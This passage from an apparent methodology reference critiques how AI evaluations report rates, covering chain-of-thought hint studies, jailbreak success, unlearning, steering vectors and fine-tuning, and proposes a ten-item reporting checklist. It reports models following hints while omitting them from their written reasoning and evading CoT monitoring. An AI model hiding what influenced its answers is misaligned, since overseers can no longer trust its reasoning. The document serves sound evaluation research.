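The 87.9% probably overestimates admissions. Young searched for keywords, some of which are ordinary words, such as "source" for a hint hidden in the question's metadata and "consistent" for a hint about an earlier answer. Thinking texts often run to thousands of tokens, so they have many more chances than a short answer to contain such a word by accident. The search also counts cases where the model mentions the hint with a keyword and then dismisses it.

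Even a correct finding that the model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint can be interpreted in more than one way. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that any written explanation has to leave things out, so one that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. That is a reasonable objection to calling the model deceptive, but it doesn't help someone who relies on the reasoning to find out what influenced the answer.

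### Hints that are hard to use without reasoning

A model can follow a hint such as "the answer is B" without working anything out, so the hint need not appear in its reasoning. METR argued that the results should differ when understanding the hint takes reasoning. It wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty for mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten unhinted attempts. A hard hint might give the answer as the length of a phrase plus 4,002. The answers were whole numbers, which made a lucky guess unlikely.

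In 21,272 runs with hints that models could not decipher without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly hid what it had done. But METR also changed what counts as an admission, accepting reasoning that either mentioned the hint or showed every major step of working it out, even if the model claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream. When METR required the model to acknowledge the hint, models were not reliably honest even with hard hints. The low count is good evidence that models' reasoning stays visible when they need it, but not that they describe their use of hints truthfully.

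METR also addressed how influenced runs were selected. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the hints more than 85% of the time, and the few runs that used them might have been unusual. METR therefore wrote a prompt that pushed the models to use hints and kept only hints that the Claude models then used at least 95% of the time. This put nearly every run in the denominator, but METR acknowledges that the prompt itself may have made the models mention hints more often than usual.

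In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Dhoot tested 11 models from six families and measured the share of all hinted runs in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. After subtracting how often the model chose the same wrong option without a hint, simple hints raised this share by 3 to 38 points, while hints that required a calculation raised it by at most about 5. Because the denominator is all hinted runs, the smaller increase may be partly due to models following the harder hints less often. Dhoot also kept only questions that a model could usually or at least sometimes answer correctly, which roughly halved how often Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to follow the harder hints. Without that filter, some of the apparent hint-following came from questions the model couldn't solve.

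### Why admission rates alone can't rank models

Different models switch their answers on different questions and in response to different hints, so their admission rates cover different cases. In *Lie to Me*, the admission rate was 79.4% when the hint was the stolen answer key but 35.5% when it was the supposed earlier answer. Two models that behave identically once a hint has influenced them can therefore have very different overall admission rates, as in this invented example.

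| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches caused by the stolen key (80% admitted) | 90 | 30 |
| Switches caused by the earlier answer (40% admitted) | 10 | 70 |
| Overall admission rate | 76% | 52% |

Comparing the models separately for each hint would remove this difference. The questions on which they switch answers could still differ, since one model might switch only when its confidence is low and another even on questions it reliably answers correctly without the hint. As with jailbroken answers, researchers could compare only the cases in which both models switched, but that would exclude every case in which either model kept its original answer.

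Multiplying the influence rate by one minus the admission rate gives the share of all hinted runs in which a model silently follows the hint. This share has the same denominator for every model. The last column below gives this share, calculated from Young's published averages. It is approximate because the influence rates include a sixth hint, a reordering of the options, which the judge did not assess.

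| Model | Influence rate | Admission rate | Silently influenced, of all hinted runs (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.2% | 73.1% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 74.8% | 10.4% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 22.4% | 39.7% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.6% | 68.3% | 14.1% |

MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 have almost the same admission rate, but DeepSeek-R1 silently follows hints about twice as often. Seed-1.6-Flash has the lowest admission rate of the twelve models, yet it silently follows hints slightly less often than Qwen3.5-27B because far fewer hints change its answer. Neither column of published rates shows these differences on its own. Dhoot found the same mismatch among newer models. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often, but GPT-5.5 was the most likely to conceal a hint it had followed.

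## What the cases share, and what a paper should report

The admission rates in the hint studies exclude every run in which the hint changed nothing, so they can't show how often a model silently follows hints. Each of the other seven kinds of study has a similar problem. The table gives one consequential choice from each.

| Case | Unit counted | Baseline | Subset scored | When the subset forms | Effect on the reported figure |
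|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits and sparse autoencoders | Prompt | Full model | Prompts the untouched model gets right | Beforehand | Hid a 14-point difference between two versions of a method |
| Steering vectors | Concept | Untouched model or prompting | Latents with a high output score | Beforehand | Raised scores two- to threefold |
| Injected concepts | Trial | Trials without an injection | Trials on which the model claimed a detection | Afterwards | Showed a fall from 43% to 38% while success over all trials rose fivefold |
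| Unlearning | Question | Original model | Questions answered correctly before unlearning | Beforehand | Raised the apparent loss from 47% to 61% in a worked example |
| Jailbreak success | Request | One response to the plain request | The most harmful of 100 responses | Afterwards | Raised the rate for plain requests from 0% to 50% |
| Jailbroken answers | Task | Harmless versions of the tasks | Tasks the model did not refuse | Afterwards | Lowered one model's loss from 16% to 0.1% |
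| Fine-tuning | Question | Untouched model | Questions the model answered | Afterwards | Turned a fall in stereotyped answers into a rise |
| Hints | Hinted run | Same question without the hint | Runs that switched to the hinted answer | Afterwards | Hid a twofold difference between two models |

The choices do not all push in the same direction, so readers can't correct for them by discounting every published percentage.

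### Recurring patterns

Five problems come up repeatedly. One is a reference gap that is unstable or arbitrary. A normalised score $r=E/G$ inherits the error in the gap $G$ as well as the error in the effect $E$. If the two errors are independent and fairly small,

$$\text{SE}(r)\approx r\sqrt{\left(\frac{\text{SE}_E}{E}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\text{SE}_G}{G}\right)^2},$$

where SE is the standard error. An effect of 15 points and a gap of 20, each with a standard error of 2 points, give a score of 75% with a standard error of 12.5 points. An effect of 3 and a gap of 4 also give 75%, but with the same 2-point errors the score's standard error is over 60 points. Large gaps, such as the one created by zeroing a model's activations, avoid this instability but can still be arbitrary.

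A setting can also look best by luck, so the choice should be tested on held-out prompts. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) applies this remedy to a search for side effects. One language model reads about 20 pairs of responses from the original and altered models and describes a difference between them. Another model then scores fresh responses against that description without being shown which model wrote them. All responses to a prompt go into the same half of the data, so near-copies can't appear in both halves. A correction for multiple tests limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.

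Even this careful design leaves some selection. Pope and colleagues tested knowledge editing, which rewrites particular facts in a model. On one set of prompts, about 41 of 135 proposed differences passed. Those that passed, the only ones included in the average, distinguished the two models' responses with a mean score of 0.626, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The lowest passing score was about 0.586, and a difference whose true score is near that level passes only with some luck. The average fell to 0.571 on other kinds of prompt, and part of that drop may come from the selection rather than from poor generalisation.

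Scoring only the responses that still qualify after an intervention is a problem whenever the intervention changes how many qualify. This affects naming accuracy for injected concepts, the accuracy of jailbroken answers and the stereotyped share of answers. Reporting the size of the denominator beside each rate largely fixes the problem, because readers can multiply the two to get the result over all cases.

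Averages hide effects that go in opposite directions on different prompts, as when steering moved many prompts the wrong way. They also dilute effects that appear on only a few prompts, such as misalignment triggered only by a coding format.

Finally, many studies have no control for a harmless change. The right control depends on the intervention:

- for a steering vector, random directions that disturb the model equally;
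- for a circuit, an equal number of random connections;
- for a recovery test after unlearning, a model that never saw the forgotten data;
- for a jailbreak, the plain request repeated equally often;
- for fine-tuning, good answers to the same training prompts;
- for an edited prompt, a paraphrase that changes as much text.

Such controls account for about a quarter of the sycophancy vector's effect and nearly all of the effect of swapping a patient's gender.

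### When conditioning is right

Conditioning suits some questions. It makes sense to test unlearning only on facts the model knew beforehand, and to judge how far an attacker can trust a jailbroken answer by the accuracy of such answers.

Selecting the best result can also be right when the concern is an attacker who can keep trying, or when the question is whether a model can ever detect an injected concept. But if a paper tries 100 steering strengths and reports the best one's score on the same prompts used to choose it, that score doesn't show what users would get, because they have to pick a strength before seeing the results.

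The studies also differ in what counts as a good score. A circuit should match the full model, and an unlearned model should match one that never saw the data, but steering has no fixed target because the right amount depends on the user. A single "percentage effect" scale for all eight cases would therefore be misleading.

### What existing guidance would have caught

No guideline covers all of this. CONSORT, the main reporting guideline for randomised medical trials, recommends reporting the number of participants at each stage, with reasons for losses and exclusions. The international guideline on estimands adds rules for events that interrupt treatment.

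*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts medical and other practice to experiments that randomly give some people access to an AI system. Among its 33 guidelines are several that would help here:

- report all exclusions with counts and reasons, and the results with and without them;
- analyse participants by the group they were assigned to;
- give effects in their original units as well as in standardised form;
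- give the control group an identical interface with the AI features disabled.

It covers only trials with human participants, so none of this formally applies to an ablated or steered model, but most of it carries over if prompts take the place of participants.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers comparing jailbreaks specify what they are measuring by stating what counts as success, which requests matter and what the attacker can do. They also recommend that researchers choose comparable estimands, check that complying with each request would count as harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack.

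Two other proposals concern AI evaluation in general. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines published results, benchmark descriptions and model details in one searchable record that flags missing settings and conflicting scores. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) proposes VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist covering the exact model version, the date of testing, the use of reasoning and tools, and the number of runs per item.

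The table sets this guidance against the five patterns. The verdicts are this reference's own.

| Guidance | Unstable or arbitrary gap | Best setting or attempt | Only surviving responses | Opposite movements | No harmless-change control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Estimand guideline | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Principles for AI trials | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
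| Chouldechova and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Evaluation Cards | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| VERSIO-AI | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |

Medical guidance is most useful for the problem of analyzing only the responses that survive, because medical researchers have long experience with patients who drop out. It is less useful when some results improve and others get worse, which most trials can't observe in individual patients. The closest guidance is in the principles for AI trials, which include reporting the range of individual effects. But none of this guidance includes counting how many prompts improved and how many got worse.

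The recommendations of Chouldechova and colleagues would have exposed the comparison of 392 responses with one, and the harmless questions about dating apps. They also propose repeating the plain request as a baseline, though not among their four recommendations. VERSIO-AI would have revealed the difference in the number of runs, but not whether it was fair. Neither VERSIO-AI nor Evaluation Cards would have revealed the biased subsets, because both mainly cover how a test is run.

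For circuits, Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report how much the circuits found with redrawn prompts overlap, disclose when a mechanism appears only under particular settings, and vary the strength of the disturbance instead of fixing it. When they varied the amount of noise added to GPT-2's input, the connections that seemed important changed too. Their advice addresses the choice of settings well, but it doesn't cover the choice of denominator.

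*REFORMS* (2024) is a broader checklist of 32 questions for scientists in any field who use machine learning. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* notes that many studies don't precisely define the phenomenon they are modelling, and many don't make clear how uncertain a model's output is. A precise definition would have helped with the 86.2% rate of "compliance given awareness", whose description didn't match its denominator. But someone could follow the checklist without noticing that an intervention had changed the denominator.

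### How often authors follow such guidance

Reuel and colleagues checked about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, most often the limit on response length or the setting for randomness. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation listed in their scheme. When developers and outsiders had both tested a model on the same benchmark, the outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers reported none.

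The figures on disagreement between sources depend on the denominator. Of the roughly 900 model-benchmark pairs that more than one party had reported, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than the 5% threshold. Of the 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric, 51.9% exceeded that threshold. The first figure is probably low because, for many of the 900 pairs, the sources reported no metric in common, so their scores can't conflict. The second is the better estimate of how often comparable scores disagree.

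Authors tend to report the items that take the least effort. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit that applied an earlier checklist to 159 medical studies of language models in leading journals. Of these studies, 96.9% named the model version, 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 15.1% described how they handled randomness. In Gringras and Salahshoor's own audit, 21.2% of papers on models with a reasoning mode reported in the full text whether it was on. Neither audit looked at interventions in particular, but they give little reason to expect that authors would adopt a new checklist on their own.

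### A minimal report

The ten items below are this reference's synthesis of the eight cases and the existing guidance, and no standards body has adopted them. The entries describe an invented study of a steering vector meant to make a model correct users who say something false. Its test set has 400 prompts, made up of 100 false claims each worded four ways.

| Item | Entry for the invented study |
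|---|---|
| 1. The estimand in one sentence | Change in the share of these 400 prompts on which the model corrects the user, with the vector compared with the untouched model, one response each, counting unreadable responses as not correcting |
| 2. Counts at every filtering step | 120 claims written; 20 dropped before testing because reviewers disagreed about them; 400 prompts run in both conditions; unreadable responses: 0 without the vector, 40 with it |
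| 3. The paired outcome table | Below |
| 4. Raw values beside normalised scores | 40% to 55%, a gain of 15 points; a written instruction reaches 70%, so the vector achieves half of the instruction's gain |
| 5. Results over all cases beside conditional ones | 15 points over 400 prompts; 19.4 points over the 360 with readable responses |
| 6. Untouched and harmless-change baselines | Untouched model 40%; 20 random vectors of equal impact average 42.5%, and the highest reaches 47% |
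| 7. Attempts and settings tried | One response per prompt; 24 combinations of layer and strength |
| 8. Held-out selection | Setting chosen on 25 other claims, where the gain was 22 points |
| 9. Uncertainty clustered by prompt and training run | 95% interval of 7 to 23 points; five vectors built from fresh training questions gain 9, 12, 15, 16 and 18 points |
| 10. Per-item data | One row per response, with the prompt, claim, vector, setting, text and judge's verdict |

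The paired outcome table needs an extra column for unreadable responses.

| | Corrects user after | Does not correct after | Unreadable after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Corrected before** | 136 | 14 | 10 | 160 |
| **Did not correct before** | 84 | 126 | 30 | 240 |
| **Total** | 220 | 140 | 40 | 400 |

The study's abstract could report 22, 19.4, 15 or 12.5 points, and each figure would be defensible. The 22 comes from the prompts used to choose the setting, the 19.4 leaves out unreadable responses, and the 12.5 subtracts the average effect of the random vectors. With the full report, readers can see how the figures relate. The table also shows that the vector made responses worse on 24 prompts, including 10 where a correct response became unreadable.

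The principles for AI trials give a similar template for the first item. A claim should name the population, the condition, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the outcome, the comparison and the period. A claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes further than the evidence. For tests on models, the claim should also state the number of attempts and the rule for handling unusable responses, because those two details explain many of the discrepancies among the eight cases.

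### Clustering by prompt and training run

Four wordings of a false claim aren't four independent tests, since a model that knows a fact will probably correct all four. In the invented study, the vector improved 84 responses and worsened 24. Treating the 400 prompts as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points. With $m$ prompts per claim, the standard error grows by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

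where $\rho$ is the correlation between the changes for two wordings of the same claim. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the factor is $\sqrt{1+3\times0.5}$, or 1.58. The standard error rises to 3.9 points, and the 95% interval widens from about 10–20 points to 7–23.

Researchers can do this without estimating $\rho$. They can draw 100 claims at random with replacement, keep all the responses for each claim together, recompute the effect, and repeat this a few thousand times. The spread of the results gives the interval. The same procedure works when a study collects many responses per prompt.

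Training adds another source of variation. If a study builds $R$ vectors and tests each on the same $C$ claims, the variance of the average gain is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{claim}}}{C},$$

where the two $\sigma$ terms are the standard deviations of the gain between vectors and between claims. Adding claims shrinks only the second term. The five vectors in the example have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so a study with one vector would keep about that much uncertainty even with a million prompts. This matters for a claim about the method. Someone who wants to know how well one particular vector works can ignore it, because the vector is already built.

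### Responses that nobody can score

The estimand guideline lists five strategies for events that interrupt a treatment. AI researchers use most of them to handle gibberish and other unusable responses, though they rarely use the guideline's names for them.

| Strategy | Applied to unreadable responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | Count them as failures | Xu and Wu's handling of cut-off responses |
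| Principal stratum | Use only prompts with usable responses in both conditions | Han's comparison of 564 questions answered before and after training |
| Hypothetical | Estimate what the response would have been if readable | Treating the misalignment rate of coherent answers as that of a fully coherent model |
| While on treatment | Judge the text up to the point where it breaks down | None of the eight cases |
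| Treatment policy | Judge whatever the model wrote | A judge that gives gibberish a low alignment score |

Under the composite strategy, every outcome is known. In the invented study, an unreadable response doesn't correct the user, so the gain is exactly 15 points on these prompts. The hypothetical strategy concerns how often the model would correct users if its text stayed readable, and those outcomes are missing for 40 prompts.

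Researchers can bound the answer without guessing. Let $n$ be the number of prompts, $b$ the successes before the intervention, $s$ the known successes after it, and $u$ the unscored responses after it. If every response before the intervention has a score, the effect $\Delta$ must satisfy

$$\frac{s-b}{n}\;\le\;\Delta\;\le\;\frac{s+u-b}{n}.$$

The lower limit comes from counting every response without a score as a failure, and the upper limit from counting every one as a success. In the example, the limits are (220 − 160) ÷ 400, or 15 points, and (220 + 40 − 160) ÷ 400, or 25 points. The width between them is the share of responses without a score, here 10%. If some responses from the untouched model also lack scores, their share adds to the width.

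Sometimes such bounds are enough to show that a rate fell. After Han's safety training, 535 of 8,139 answers were stereotyped and 148 were unreadable. The stereotyped share is therefore between 6.6% and 8.4%, depending on how many of the unreadable answers were stereotyped, which is well below the original 17.2%.

In other studies the bounds are too wide to be useful. If the model that Gupta and colleagues trained on unpopular tastes always wrote coherently, its misalignment rate could be anywhere from 4.5% to 28%. For the model trained on answers about excrement, the range is 3.9% to 17.3%. The ranges overlap, so the data can't show which model would be more misaligned if both wrote coherently. Narrowing the ranges would require an assumption about the incoherent answers, which Gupta and colleagues would have to defend.

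These limits account only for missing scores, so a study should also account for chance variation between prompts and mistakes by the judge.

### Cost, clutter and false uniformity

Most of the ten items require no new experiments, since the estimand, the counts, the paired table and the results over all cases come from data the researchers already have. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the three core items of VERSIO-AI would add about two sentences to most papers.

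The controls take extra compute. In the invented study, the main comparison takes 800 responses, trying 24 settings on 100 other prompts takes 2,400, and testing four more vectors takes 1,600. Running 20 random vectors on all 400 prompts would take 8,000, but running them on a random quarter of the claims would take only 2,000 and still give a usable baseline. Fine-tuning a large model five times takes much more compute. A team that can fine-tune only once should say so and limit its conclusions to the resulting model.

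The principles for AI trials argue against adopting only some of their guidelines, since strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. Reuel and colleagues consider a partly completed record still useful, however, and for experiments on models this seems right. A file of per-item results lets other people build the paired table, change the denominator and cluster the errors, even if the authors did none of this. Without it, they may have to start again, as Chouldechova and colleagues did when the logged data from earlier jailbreak studies proved insufficient. Researchers who can't safely publish harmful responses can still publish the verdicts. But a data file can't replace a missing control or recover unrecorded settings.

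To avoid clutter, an abstract or a summary for policymakers can give the estimand, the raw effect and its interval in one sentence and leave the rest for an appendix. Evaluation Cards similarly offer a plain-language view and a technical view of the same record.

A shared format may also make results look more comparable than they are. Reuel and colleagues' record for one popular benchmark lists scores of 76.4% and 12.0% for the same model, QwQ-32B, from two different sources, presumably because the tests differed. The minimal report therefore starts with the estimand and doesn't prescribe a standard denominator. Two studies can complete all ten items and still measure different things, and the first line of each report should make this obvious.

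Some studies need to report far less. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that only aims to find examples of bad behaviour. A researcher who wants to show that a model can be made to give a dangerous answer needs to report one verified example and how to get it, but not a percentage.
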